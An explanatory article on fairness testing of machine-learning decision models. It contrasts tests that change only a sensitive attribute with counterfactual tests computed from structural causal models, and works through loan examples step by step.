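# Generating counterfactual fairness tests that follow the causal effects of changing a sensitive attribute

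## Fairness tests, sensitive attributes and causal models

A fairness test checks whether a program that makes decisions about people treats them differently because of a characteristic such as sex, race or age. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on loan applications, and the model refuses a woman's application. A tester who suspects sex discrimination wants to know whether the decision would have been different had she been a man. The bank has no record of such an application, so the tester writes the one the woman would have sent as a man, runs the model on it and compares the two decisions.

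Most of the difficulty is in writing that second application. The simplest method is to change the entry for sex and copy every other entry. But if she had been a man, her occupation and income might also have been different. To reflect this in the second application, a tester needs an account of how sex affects occupation and income. A counterfactual fairness test relies on such an account. In this example, sex is the *sensitive attribute* (some authors say protected attribute), a characteristic on which the decision should not wrongly depend.

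### The parts of a fairness test

The *model under test* is the trained program whose decisions the tester is checking. A *test pair* consists of a person's record and a changed version of it, which the tester gives to the model as two inputs. A *generator* is a program that produces many test pairs, and the *test oracle* is the rule for deciding whether the model's outputs for a pair count as a failure.

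An ordinary software test needs only one input. To check a sorting routine, a tester supplies a list and compares the result with the correctly sorted list, which can be worked out beforehand. A loan model can't be tested this way, because whether a given applicant should get the loan is itself a hard question. But the tester can expect the decision to stay the same when the applicant's sensitive attribute is changed. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced the first automatic generator of discrimination tests based on this idea. It uses the equality of the two outputs as the oracle, so nobody has to label applications as deserving or undeserving. Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*, where the tester knows how two outputs should relate without knowing what either should be.

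The oracle problem remains even with the second input. In *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as harder here than in traditional testing. The tester has to consider people from different groups at once, and fairness has several definitions, some of which no model can satisfy together. Each definition may need its own oracle.

Testers have to generate the pairs because real data seldom contain them. A bank, for example, is unlikely to have records of two applicants who match in everything but sex. Listing every possible pair is also impractical. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a census dataset with 19 features, which allow about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> different inputs.

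### Individual and group fairness

Definitions of fairness mostly fall into two families. *Group fairness* compares rates between groups. Its simplest version, statistical parity, requires the share of women who get the loan to equal the share of men who do. A tester can check this using the bank's existing records, without creating hypothetical applicants.

Software can discriminate even when it approves two groups at equal rates. Galhotra and colleagues imagine loan software that approves a random 30 per cent of purple applicants and the 30 per cent of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but savings affect the decision only for green applicants. Discrimination can also cancel out in the rates, when the software favours the green applicant in one pair of otherwise identical applications and the purple applicant in another.

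*Individual fairness* instead requires that similar people get similar outcomes. Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022), in *Software Fairness*, write the condition as

$$|f(a) - f(a')| \le \tau$$

where $f$ is the program, $a$ and $a'$ are two similar individuals, and $\tau$ is a tolerance that the tester chooses to suit the inputs and the model. For a yes-or-no loan decision the tolerance is naturally zero, and the condition is simply that both get the same answer. The formula leaves open who counts as similar to whom, and the two criteria that matter most for generating test pairs differ on exactly that.

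### Two criteria for the same applicant

$A$ denotes the sensitive attribute, $X$ all the other features in a person's record, and $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction or decision. Both criteria start from one person's $X$ and $A$.

The **attribute-only criterion** comes from Galhotra and colleagues. It requires the same output for any two inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, for any individual $i$ there must be no other individual $j$ such that

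$$X^{(i)} = X^{(j)}, \quad A^{(i)} \neq A^{(j)} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{Y}(X^{(i)}, A^{(i)}) \neq \hat{Y}(X^{(j)}, A^{(j)}).$$

The individual $j$ need not exist, because the tester creates $j$ by editing $i$'s record. Du and Chen illustrate this with a model that uses four features (age, relationship, class of work and occupation) to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The model predicts no for a person coded as {23, 1, 3, 7}, but yes when the tester changes only the age, to 33. The record {23, 1, 3, 7} is therefore an *individual discriminatory instance*, an input whose decision differs from that of its edited version. Generators search for such inputs, and Galhotra and colleagues measure how much a program discriminates by the fraction of all inputs that are discriminatory in this way.

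**Counterfactual fairness** is the criterion that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced. A decision is fair to a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person had belonged to a different group. In such a world some of the person's other features might have been different as well. Chen and colleagues write $x'$ for the features as they would have been, and state the criterion as

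$$P(\hat{Y}(x, a) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}(x', a') = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute can take. An attribute-only test compares $(x, a)$ with $(x, a')$. A counterfactual test compares $(x, a)$ with $(x', a')$. The whole difference is the prime on the $x$, and finding $x'$ takes knowledge that the bank's data may not contain.

Chen and colleagues point out that both criteria amount to individual fairness with different measures of similarity. The attribute-only criterion compares the applicant with a man who has her income and job, while counterfactual fairness compares her with the man she would have been, whose income and job may well be different. When people disagree about a test result, it is often because they disagree about which comparison is right.

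The software testing literature usually calls the attribute-only criterion "causal fairness", although the criterion ignores every causal link between the sensitive attribute and the other features. Galhotra and colleagues used the word "causal" to contrast their method with earlier ones that measured correlations between inputs and outputs. Running a program twice with one input changed is indeed a causal experiment on the program, but it gives no information about how sex affects anybody's income. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (2025) uses the term differently, to mean that the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, which is tested by intervening on the attribute and comparing outcome distributions. The names "attribute-only test" and "counterfactual test" are clumsier but clearly distinguish the two kinds of test.

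### Causal graphs and structural equations

To find $x'$ a tester needs a causal model. The standard kind, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, begins with a *causal graph*: a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect and no chain of arrows leads back to its own start. A small graph for the loan applicant has three variables:

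- sex → income
- income → decision
- sex → decision

A variable's *parents* are its direct causes, so the parents of the decision here are sex and income. The *descendants* of sex are the variables you can reach from it by following arrows, which here are income and the decision. Income is also a *mediator* because it lies on a path from sex to the decision, so part of any effect of sex on the decision may pass through it. If the tester added the applicant's age to the graph, no arrow would run from sex to age. Age would be a non-descendant of sex, so it would keep its value in the second application.

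Two of the three arrows end at the decision and describe the bank's model, so the tester can study them by running it. The third, from sex to income, describes the labour market, and running the model cannot show whether that effect exists or how strong it is. An attribute-only test holds income fixed, so it examines only the direct arrow from sex to the decision.

The graph alone does not give the tester an income to write down. For that, each variable needs a *structural equation*, a rule that computes its value from its parents and from *background factors*. In Kusner and colleagues' notation,

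$$V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_{pa_i})$$

where $V_i$ is an observed variable, $pa_i$ are its parents and $U_{pa_i}$ are the background factors that bear on it. For income, the equation takes in the person's sex and a background term for everything else that moves incomes: luck, say, or the state of the local job market when she started work. Background factors are unobserved, and nothing in the graph may cause them. Schooling would therefore be a poor candidate if sex influences how long people stay in school. It would belong in the graph as a second mediator. A graph together with its equations is a *structural causal model*.

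Background factors let the model describe a particular person. Two women with the same job can earn different amounts, and in the model all of that difference comes from their background factors. Once these factors have values, the equations determine every other variable.

In an *intervention* on sex, the tester replaces the equation that normally determines it with a fixed value. The other equations stay the same, so the change passes along the arrows only to the descendants of sex. The counterfactual keeps a female applicant's own background factors, so only sex and its effects can account for a difference between her actual and counterfactual incomes. If the tester instead compared her with a male applicant from the files, differences in their background factors might explain any gap in income.

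With these terms Kusner and colleagues' own definition is readable. Let $e$ stand for the evidence about a person, which is the actual record: features $x$ and attribute value $a$. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, whatever the record,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid e) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid e)$$

for all $y$ and all attainable $a'$. The subscript $A \leftarrow a'$ marks an intervention that sets the attribute to $a'$. The same $e$ stands after the bar on both sides, and this is easy to misread. Even on the right, where the attribute has a different value, the evidence is still the actual woman's actual record, because that record is the tester's only source of information about her background factors $U$. Usually it does not pin them down completely, which is why the definition compares probabilities and not two single decisions. Getting from the record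 to the counterfactual features takes a three-step calculation that Pearl called abduction, action and prediction.

A model that uses only non-descendants of the sensitive attribute is counterfactually fair, because intervening on the attribute does not change the model's inputs. Kusner and colleagues prove this as a lemma. The converse is false, since a model that uses descendants can still be fair if their influence happens to cancel out, though Kusner and colleagues do not expect this in general. A tester can therefore look for failures in models that use descendants, and income, occupation and address are all plausible descendants of sex or race.

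All of this depends on having the equations, and Kusner and colleagues concede that specifying them is "a strong assumption". A tester with the wrong equation for income will write the wrong second application, and comparing the decisions will not reveal the error.

### How far test generation has come

Chen and colleagues describe test input generation for counterfactual fairness as "relatively unmatured and more challenging" than generation for the attribute-only criterion. Researchers must first analyze the causal relations among the features, then respect those relations whenever they change the sensitive attribute. Handling several sensitive attributes at once is even harder, because a feature such as income may have to change in response to both sex and race.

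Their table of techniques supports this. It lists 24 entries under random, search-based and verification-based generation, the approaches that testers mostly use on tabular data. Of these, 21 use the attribute-only criterion and one uses counterfactual fairness. Most of the other techniques that the survey files under counterfactual fairness generate text or images. Counterfactual generators are harder to set up, which explains the imbalance. They need a new causal model for every domain, whereas a tester can apply Galhotra and colleagues' generator to a new dataset within hours, using only a schema of valid inputs.

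In an August 2022 preprint of the survey, Chen and colleagues had no separate entry for "causal fairness". They explained counterfactual fairness as a comparison in which the variables other than the sensitive attribute are "controlled", which is much closer to the attribute-only criterion. They added both the distinction and the assessment in revision, and both appear in the version that the journal accepted in 2024. Since specialists could conflate the two ideas in 2022, it is worth checking which one a tool described as "counterfactual" actually tests.

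Later surveys have not overturned the verdict, though their counts are weaker evidence than they appear. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, updated their search in September 2025 and found that only 2 of 95 studies included counterfactual fairness among their metrics. They class neither as a testing or verification method. However, their search required the word "software", which appears in neither the title nor the abstract of Kusner and colleagues' paper, so it probably missed much machine-learning research. They also find just two studies of "causal fairness", against the 21 entries in the older table, presumably because they count most such work as individual fairness. Soremekun and colleagues review 164 publications in the journal version of *Software Fairness* (2025). They describe conditional, sequential and intersectional fairness as under-explored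 but make no specific comment on how well counterfactual fairness has been explored.

The term "counterfactual fairness" has spread to language models, for which *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated generator of test data. For tabular models, Du and Chen still described the usual generator in October 2025 as pairing two records that differ only in the sensitive attribute, and they criticized existing generators for ignoring how that attribute relates to the other features. Their own tool, CausalFT, builds a causal graph to find the one feature most strongly tied to the sensitive attribute, then lets both differ within a test pair. But it draws the linked feature's new value at random instead of computing it from a structural equation, so the second record is still not the one the same person would have had with a different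 value of the sensitive attribute.

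## Why changing only the sensitive attribute can mislead

Attribute-only generators have become very fast at finding failures since 2017. But a failure may not tell us much about how a model treats real applicants, and a model can pass every attribute-only test and still disadvantage women because of their sex. Both problems arise because the two members of each test pair differ only in the sensitive attribute.

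### From random sampling to guided search

The original generator is Themis, the program in which Galhotra and colleagues implemented the attribute-only criterion. The tester supplies the software, a list of features with their allowed values, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis draws a random value for every feature and runs the software on the resulting record. It then tries the other values of the sensitive attribute until the output changes or the values run out. It repeats this with fresh records and tracks the fraction $p$ whose output changed. After $r$ records the margin of error is

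$$z^*\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}$$

where $z^*$ depends on the confidence level (about 2.58 for 99 per cent). Themis stops once the margin falls below the tester's limit. If the true fraction is 11 per cent, getting within one percentage point of it takes about 6,500 records.

Galhotra and colleagues tested a decision tree whose designers had tried to prevent gender discrimination. Its rates of favourable outcomes for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points. Yet changing gender alone altered the output for 11.27 per cent of the records, so comparing the two groups' rates missed most of the problem.

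Random sampling is fine for estimating a fraction, but it is slow at collecting failing inputs, which developers want for retraining the model. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, found that only about 0.35 per cent of random inputs to a small neural network were discriminatory. Their generator, Aequitas, therefore searches in two phases. The global phase samples at random, as Themis does, until it has some failures. If 1 per cent of all inputs are discriminatory, 300 draws have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The local phase takes each failing record, raises or lowers one of its non-sensitive features by one unit, and tests again. The idea is that a reasonably robust model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the neighbours of a failing record will probably fail too. The most elaborate version of Aequitas also favours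 the features and directions of change that have produced failures so far.

This version took 208 seconds to find 10,000 discriminatory inputs for the neural network, while random testing took 6,157 seconds. On another classifier, designed with fairness in mind, 70 per cent of the inputs it generated were discriminatory. Udeshi and colleagues put the share of discriminatory inputs in the whole input space at under 4 per cent. Only this smaller figure measures how much the model discriminates, because the 70 per cent depends on where Aequitas searched.

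In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) replaced random steps with steps guided by gradients, which measure how fast a neural network's output changes as each input feature changes. Computing gradients requires access to the inside of the model, whereas Themis and Aequitas only need to run it. The global phase of Zhang and colleagues' generator, ADF, starts from a real record. Among the versions of this record with a different sensitive attribute, ADF picks the one whose output differs most from the original's. It then changes both records together, one unit at a time, along the features whose gradients have the same sign in both. This pushes the pair towards the *decision boundary*, where the model switches from no to yes, in the hope that one record crosses before the other. The local phase mostly changes features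 with small gradients, so that a pair with different decisions keeps them. The paper reports that ADF found about 25 times as many discriminatory inputs on tabular data as earlier methods did in the same time.

Chen and colleagues describe two successors to ADF that refine its search. EIDIG adds momentum so that the search does not get stuck, and NeuronFair guides the search using the neurons most responsible for the bias. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) presents DICE, which grades failures by severity. DICE tests a record with every combination of sensitive attribute values and measures in bits how much the outputs depend on them. For a person with 16 such variants, the score ranges from 0 bits if all get the same output to 4 bits if all get different outputs. A graded score also guides the search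 better than a plain pass or fail. In 15 minutes on census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, DICE generated about 79,000 discriminatory inputs, NeuronFair 21,600, ADF 18,200 and Aequitas 10,400.

These tools are still in use. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) divides the field into black-box generators such as Themis and white-box ones such as ADF, NeuronFair and DICE. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) calls tests that perturb only sensitive attributes "prevalent". *Fairness Invariants* (2026) uses an implementation of Themis, a method from 2017, to find discriminatory inputs for neural networks, but its tests for symbolic programs also update the features that depend on the sensitive attribute. Most of the progress since 2017 has been in choosing the first record of each pair, and the second is usually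 still a copy with only the sensitive attribute changed.

### Two models that separate the tests

It is tempting to treat the attribute-only test as a rough version of the counterfactual test, one that catches the worst cases and misses some subtle ones. A small example rules this out. Let $A$ be 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, let $X$ be income in thousands, and suppose the true structural equation is

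$$X = bA + U$$

where $U$ stands for the background factors and $b$ is the effect of sex on income. Take $b = 10$, so that the same person would earn 10,000 more as a man. One bank scores applicants by income alone, $f_1 = X$. Another subtracts the effect of sex first, $f_2 = X - bA$.

Consider a woman with an income of 30. Her background term is $U = 30 - 10 \times 0 = 30$. The attribute-only test compares her with a man who earns 30. The counterfactual test keeps her $U$ and changes $A$ to 1, so it compares her with a man who earns $10 + 30 = 40$.

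| Record | Score from $f_1 = X$ | Score from $f_2 = X - bA$ |
|---|---|---|
| The woman (A = 0, X = 30) | 30 | 30 |
| Attribute-only version (A = 1, X = 30) | 30 | 20 |
| Counterfactual version (A = 1, X = 40) | 40 | 30 |

The same results hold for every applicant. The first model ignores $A$, so it passes every attribute-only test, but its score shifts by $b$ in the counterfactual test. The second model's score is $X - bA = U$, which stays fixed in the counterfactual, so it always passes the counterfactual test. It fails the attribute-only test because changing $A$ from 0 to 1 while holding $X$ fixed lowers its score by $b$. So passing one test does not guarantee passing the other, as long as $b$ is not zero.

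The shift is harder to see in yes-or-no decisions. If the first bank lends at a score of 35 or more, it refuses the woman and accepts her counterfactual version. But it accepts both a woman with an income of 60 and her counterfactual version. The decision changes only for applicants whose scores lie within $b$ of the cut-off, so a tester who tries a handful of records may find none of them.

A bank also cannot pass both tests here with a sensible score. To pass the attribute-only test on every input, the score must depend on $X$ alone. To pass the counterfactual test as well, it must be the same at $x$ and $x + b$ for every $x$. A score that never falls as income rises can meet both conditions only if it is constant. To pass both tests with a sensible score, the bank would need further features that sex does not influence, such as age.

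Galhotra and colleagues argue that because counterfactual fairness compares probabilities of outputs, it can miss discrimination when software favours some purple applicants and disfavours other, similar ones. This is a fair objection to comparing whole populations, where the two effects can cancel out. But the definition from Kusner and colleagues conditions on one person's record. If the software has no randomness, it gives that record a single output with probability 1. The definition then requires the same output with probability 1 in the counterfactual, so opposite effects on different people can't cancel out.

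### Records that hardly occur

Attribute-only tests can also produce unrealistic records. Themis draws each feature separately, so it can easily combine an age of 18 with a doctorate and two decades of marriage. Changing only the sensitive attribute can cause the same problem even when the original record is real. For example, changing only the age of a 50-year-old with 30 years of work experience to 25 creates a record that no real person could match. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that education correlates with age and that changing one without the other may give unrepresentative inputs.

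ADF starts from real records but soon turns them into artificial ones. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, the first census record has the native country code 100, which means the country is missing. ADF follows the gradient and subtracts one, but 99 is not a valid code, so a "clip" function replaces it with 39, the highest valid one. The record now lists a specific country, and four other features have also changed. The result counts as a discriminatory input, even though clipping only keeps each value within its own range and does not check whether the values make sense together.

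The training data contain few or no examples like these, so the model's output for them is unreliable. Udeshi and colleagues write that Aequitas produces no false positives, which is true in the sense that the model does give different outputs for the two records, but that difference may never affect an actual applicant.

Galhotra and colleagues also define a score that partly addresses this, *apparent discrimination*, which is the same fraction computed over a chosen set of inputs, such as records typical of a bank's customers. They warn that restricting the inputs can hide discrimination, because a model may treat unusual but real applicants badly. The score over all inputs describes the program, while the apparent score comes closer to what the bank's customers experience. A tester who reports only the score over all inputs should not present it as the share of people who suffer discrimination.

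Another approach is to generate more natural records. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, complain that existing generators can produce tests such as a loan to a 10-year-old. Their tool, LIMI, uses a *generative adversarial network*, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One turns lists of random numbers into artificial records, and the other tries to tell these records from real ones. After training, the first network produces records that resemble the data. LIMI then works as follows:

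1. It generates many artificial records and asks the model under test to classify each one.
2. In the space of random numbers, it fits a flat boundary between the numbers that led to a yes and those that led to a no.
3. It moves new random numbers onto this boundary, and also tries a point on either side in case the fit is slightly off.
4. It turns these points back into records, changes the sensitive attribute and checks whether the decision changes.

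LIMI found on average 9.42 times as many discriminatory inputs as six earlier methods, and improved naturalness (statistical closeness to the original dataset) by 19.65 per cent.

This improves only the first record. Xiao and colleagues still require the two records to match in everything except the sensitive attribute. If sex affects income, changing the sex on a typical woman's record can produce an atypical man's record. RULER, which Chen and colleagues describe, does allow small changes in non-sensitive features, and Du and Chen's CausalFT varies one linked feature, but neither computes what those features would have been if the sensitive attribute had been different. A counterfactual test computes this with a causal model, so its second record is only as realistic as that model.

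### Two kinds of comparison

Lawyers and social scientists debated the right comparison long before software testers did. In a discrimination claim, the *complainant* is the person who complains, and the *comparator* is a similar person from another group, real or hypothetical, whose treatment serves as the benchmark. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish two ways to construct a comparator.

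The "all else equal" comparator (*ceteris paribus*) has a different sensitive attribute and otherwise matches the complainant as closely as possible. Formally, for a complainant $i$ and comparator $i'$,

$$d(x_i, x_{i'}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad a_i \neq a_{i'}$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of non-sensitive features and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the second record of an attribute-only test. The other comparator comes from "changing what needs to be changed" (*mutatis mutandis*). Its distance function also takes the sensitive attribute into account, so two people with different records can count as similar once the effect of the attribute on those records is allowed for. Counterfactual fairness uses this kind. If the attribute is statistically independent of the other features, nothing needs adjusting and the two comparators are the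 same.

Álvarez and Ruggieri illustrate this with a university that grants tenure purely on the number of publications. Clara and Mike each have 12 papers, and the university denies them both tenure, so comparing her with Mike defeats her discrimination claim. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers finds that parenthood reduces women's publications more than men's. If she would have published six more papers as a man, her proper comparator is Vincent, who has 18 and has just received tenure, and this comparison supports her claim. The result depends on the size of that difference. If it were smaller, the comparator might also fall short of tenure, and Clara's claim would then fail.

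*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) gives a numerical example in which a bank decides using only salary and account balance. The bank would pass any test that changes only the applicant's sex, because sex is not an input to its model. It rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. Under the assumed structural equations, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 had she been a man.

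Álvarez and Ruggieri don't call either comparator wrong. They argue that any measure of similarity contains a value judgement, and that the idea of similarity is circular because one has to decide what makes people similar before one can find similar people. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whose argument they discuss at length, goes further. She holds that comparing people who differ only in skin colour misses how race shapes the rest of their lives, and she is sceptical of all causal models of discrimination. Álvarez and Ruggieri accept her criticism of the all-else-equal comparison but keep the causal model because, they say, she offers no alternative way to produce evidence. This practical reply will satisfy a tester who has to deliver a result, but it may not satisfy someone who doubts that "the same person with a different race" means anything.

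### The case for attribute-only tests, and the law

Attribute-only tests are still useful. They are easy to run and need no causal model, so nobody can challenge the result by disputing a causal graph. When two records differ only in sex and a deterministic model gives them different decisions, sex caused the difference. A counterfactual failure is less specific, because sex and income have both changed and either may be responsible. Running both tests on the same person helps narrow down the cause. If the model passes the attribute-only test but fails the counterfactual test, the difference in decisions came through the other features.

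This corresponds roughly to a distinction in European Union law. Álvarez and Ruggieri explain that *direct discrimination* occurs when the decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself, and *indirect discrimination* when the decision-maker uses a seemingly neutral attribute that carries information about the protected one. The closest terms in United States law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. In the loan graph, direct discrimination is the arrow from sex to the decision, and indirect discrimination is the path through income. An attribute-only test examines only the arrow. A counterfactual test examines both, or only the path if the model does not receive the attribute.

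Many models do not receive the sensitive attribute as an input, but they can still discriminate. Udeshi and colleagues give the example of a city where ethnic groups live in particular areas, so a lender's model can infer ethnicity from location. They offer this as a reason to test models, but their own test changes only the attributes that the tester has listed as sensitive. Unless the tester lists location, a model that does not receive ethnicity will pass, even if it infers ethnicity from location. In 2016, Amazon used software to choose which areas of the United States would get free same-day delivery. According to Galhotra and colleagues, the software did not explicitly consider race, yet it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood was included. A test that changed only race would have missed this, because the software had no race input to change.

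The tests do not always match legal categories. Some legal scholars argue that a model that infers the protected attribute from other features should count as discriminating directly, even though it would pass an attribute-only test. The model $f_2 = X - bA$ uses sex to remove the effect of sex on income, so it treats a man and a woman with equal incomes differently. A bank that adopted it to pass a counterfactual test might face a claim of direct discrimination, which EU law in principle does not allow a defendant to justify.

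Indirect discrimination, by contrast, can be justified if the practice has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. Test results matter earlier, when the complainant must present *prima facie* evidence, which is enough for a judge to presume discrimination unless the defendant rebuts it. A bank whose model fails a counterfactual test because of income could still argue that it needs to know whether applicants can repay. Courts settle such arguments case by case, so the same model with the same test results might be lawful in one use and unlawful in another.

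## Computing the counterfactual input step by step

A counterfactual test needs a complete second record, with a value in every field that the model reads. Given a structural causal model, a tester can compute that record in Pearl's three steps:

1. *Abduction*: work out the person's background factors from the actual record.
2. *Action*: replace the equation for the sensitive attribute with its new value.
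3. *Prediction*: recompute the attribute's descendants with the same background factors, taking each feature only after its parents.

### One loan application

In this invented example, two structural equations describe a bank's applicants. Amounts are in thousands, and this time $A$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.

$$\text{salary} = 60 - 10A + U_1$$

$$\text{savings} = 5 - 2A + 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U_2$$

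The bank computes a score, salary + 2 × savings, and approves anyone who scores at least 108. A woman with a salary of 55 and savings of 18 scores 91, so the bank rejects her.

Abduction solves the equations for her background factors. The salary equation gives $U_1 = 55 - 60 + 10 = 5$, so she earns 5 more than the average woman. The savings equation gives $U_2 = 18 - 5 + 2 - 0.3 \times 55 = -1.5$. The action step sets $A$ to 0. Prediction then gives her a salary of $60 + 5 = 65$ and uses it to compute savings of $5 + 0.3 \times 65 - 1.5 = 23$. Her score as a man is 111, and the bank approves.

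| Record | Salary | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 55 | 18 | 91 | reject |
| Only $A$ changed | 55 | 18 | 91 | reject |
| Only direct effects of $A$ added | 65 | 20 | 105 | reject |
| Full counterfactual | 65 | 23 | 111 | approve |

The third row shows an easy mistake, which is to leave out part of the change in savings. The equations show that being a woman lowers salary by 10 and directly lowers savings by 2. Savings also depend on salary, so the extra 10 of salary adds another 3 to savings. If a tester only adds 10 and 2 to the recorded values, the score stops at 105 and the test misses the failure. A program that recomputed savings before salary would make the same mistake because it would use the old salary of 55.

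Alvarez and Ruggieri work through an example with the same structure, in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$ with coefficient $\alpha$ and $X_3$ with coefficient $\beta_1$, while $X_2$ affects $X_3$ with coefficient $\beta_2$. The total effect of $X_1$ on $X_3$ is $\beta_1 + \alpha\beta_2$. For the loan applicant, this is $-2 + (-10)(0.3) = -5$, which accounts for the whole gap between savings of 18 and 23.

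The procedure also has a compact general form. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) writes the counterfactual value of feature $i$ as

$$\tilde{y}_i = g_{\tilde{y}_{<i}}\left(g^{-1}_{y_{<i}}(y_i)\right)$$

where $g$ is the feature's structural equation, read as a function of its background factor, and the subscript holds the values of its parents. The inner part runs the equation backwards with the actual parents to recover the background factor. The outer part runs it forwards with the counterfactual parents. The paper applies this to chest X-ray data, changing a patient's age, race, sex and disease status one at a time and then all together.

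### What the intervention leaves alone

If the bank also records age, the program can copy it, because the equation for age contains neither sex nor anything that sex affects. This holds even if the bank's female customers are older on average than its male customers, since a correlation in the data doesn't make age a descendant of sex.

The causes of the sensitive attribute stay fixed too, because the action step cuts every arrow that leads into the attribute. Usually there are no such arrows, since testers mostly assume that nothing in the graph causes sex, race or age. Under this assumption, a person's sex also carries no information about the background factors behind their salary. If a hidden factor influenced both sex and salary, abduction would have to treat the person's recorded sex as evidence about that factor.

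The assumption can fail for race. Kusner and colleagues describe a causal graph in which the mother's race is a cause of the applicant's race. Changing the applicant's race does not change the mother's, so a model that relied on the mother's race could pass the test. They therefore count the mother's race as a sensitive attribute too, and in general include every sensitive attribute's ancestors in the graph.

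### When the record leaves several possibilities

In the loan example, each feature's equation adds a background factor specific to that feature. Subtraction therefore recovers the factor exactly, and the counterfactual is a single record. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) audit classifiers with single counterfactuals of this kind in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. In their illustration, a tax authority's model predicts fraud from income, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and being a local rather than an immigrant adds 0.2 to income. Bob, a local with an income of 0.9, would have had an income of 0.7 as an immigrant. The model is fair to him if it still gives him a low probability of fraud.

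Subtraction does not work for a yes-or-no feature. Suppose 40 per cent of women and 55 per cent of men own their homes, and sex is the only recorded cause. A common model gives each person a background factor $U$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A woman owns her home if $U$ is below 0.4, and a man does if it is below 0.55. If a woman rents, the tester learns only that her $U$ is between 0.4 and 1. As a man, she would own a home if her $U$ is below 0.55, which covers 0.15 of that 0.6 range. Her counterfactual is therefore a distribution, with a 25 per cent chance of owning and a 75 per cent chance of renting. The tester has to run the model being tested on both versions and weight the results by these probabilities, or draw many samples.

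For variables with three or more unordered categories, Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, use a Gumbel-max race. Each category's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the category with the highest score is selected. With Gumbel random numbers, each category's chance of being selected equals its probability. Abduction draws sets of random numbers for which the recorded category has the highest score. Prediction keeps those numbers, substitutes the new probabilities and selects the category with the highest new score.

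Suppose women work in clerical jobs, sales and management with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and men with probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 per cent. For a woman in a clerical job, the race gives a 60 per cent chance that she would still be a clerk if she were a man, a 10 per cent chance that she would work in sales and a 30 per cent chance that she would work in management. A tester who skipped abduction and drew a job from the men's probabilities would ignore what her record shows about her and make her a clerk only 30 per cent of the time.

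A hidden cause shared by several features also leads to a range of possible counterfactual inputs. In one model of 21,790 American law students, Kusner and colleagues assume that a student's unobserved "knowledge" affects their earlier grades, entrance exam score and first-year law school grade. A student's scores don't determine this knowledge exactly, so they sample plausible values by simulation. They then generate data with the students' actual and altered race or sex and compare the distributions of predicted first-year grades. A predictor that used every feature gave different distributions when race changed, but almost the same ones when sex changed. Changing sex hardly altered the inputs because the fitted effects of being male or female were equal for the exam score (1.1 for both) and close for grades (0.93 and 1.06).

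### The simulation algorithm of Karvanen and colleagues

For a model with only discrete variables, a program can list the possible values of the background factors and discard those that contradict the record. If the model is linear with normally distributed noise, there is an exact formula. *Simulating counterfactuals* (Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola, 2023) shows how much abduction contributes in a small linear example. Let $Z = U_Z$, $X = Z + U_X$ and $Y = X + Z + U_Y$, where each $U$ is standard normal, and suppose the record shows only that $Y = 1$. If $X$ had been $-1$, $Y$ would have followed a normal distribution with mean $-0.5$ and variance $0.5$. Without the evidence that $Y = 1$, the mean would be $-1$ and the variance $2$.

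Records that mix numbers and categories, in models with hidden common causes, rarely allow an exact formula. Simply simulating people until one matches the record doesn't work either, since the chance of drawing a salary of exactly 55 is zero. Karvanen and colleagues get around this by adjusting the simulated people to fit. Suppose that a hidden factor, family wealth, raises both salary and savings in the loan example, and that the record also lists home ownership. Their algorithm would run as follows:

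1. Draw a large number of candidates, say 1,000. Each is a full set of background factors, including family wealth, and the equations turn it into a simulated applicant.
2. Take the recorded features in causal order. For a continuous feature such as salary, change each candidate's own salary term until the equation gives exactly 55. With additive noise this is a subtraction. Otherwise the program finds the value by binary search.
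3. Weight each candidate by how probable a salary of 55 is given its other factors, and redraw 1,000 candidates in proportion to the weights. A candidate from a very rich family would need an improbably bad salary term to earn only 55, so it seldom survives.
4. For a discrete feature such as home ownership, keep the candidates that already have the recorded value and redraw 1,000 from those.
5. Once the candidates match the whole record, set the sensitive attribute to its new value and run the equations forward with the surviving background factors.

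The first four steps are abduction, and the last combines action and prediction. The tester runs the model on all 1,000 resulting versions of the second record. In the original loan example, which has no hidden common cause, every candidate would have $U_1 = 5$ and $U_2 = -1.5$, so the 1,000 versions would be identical.

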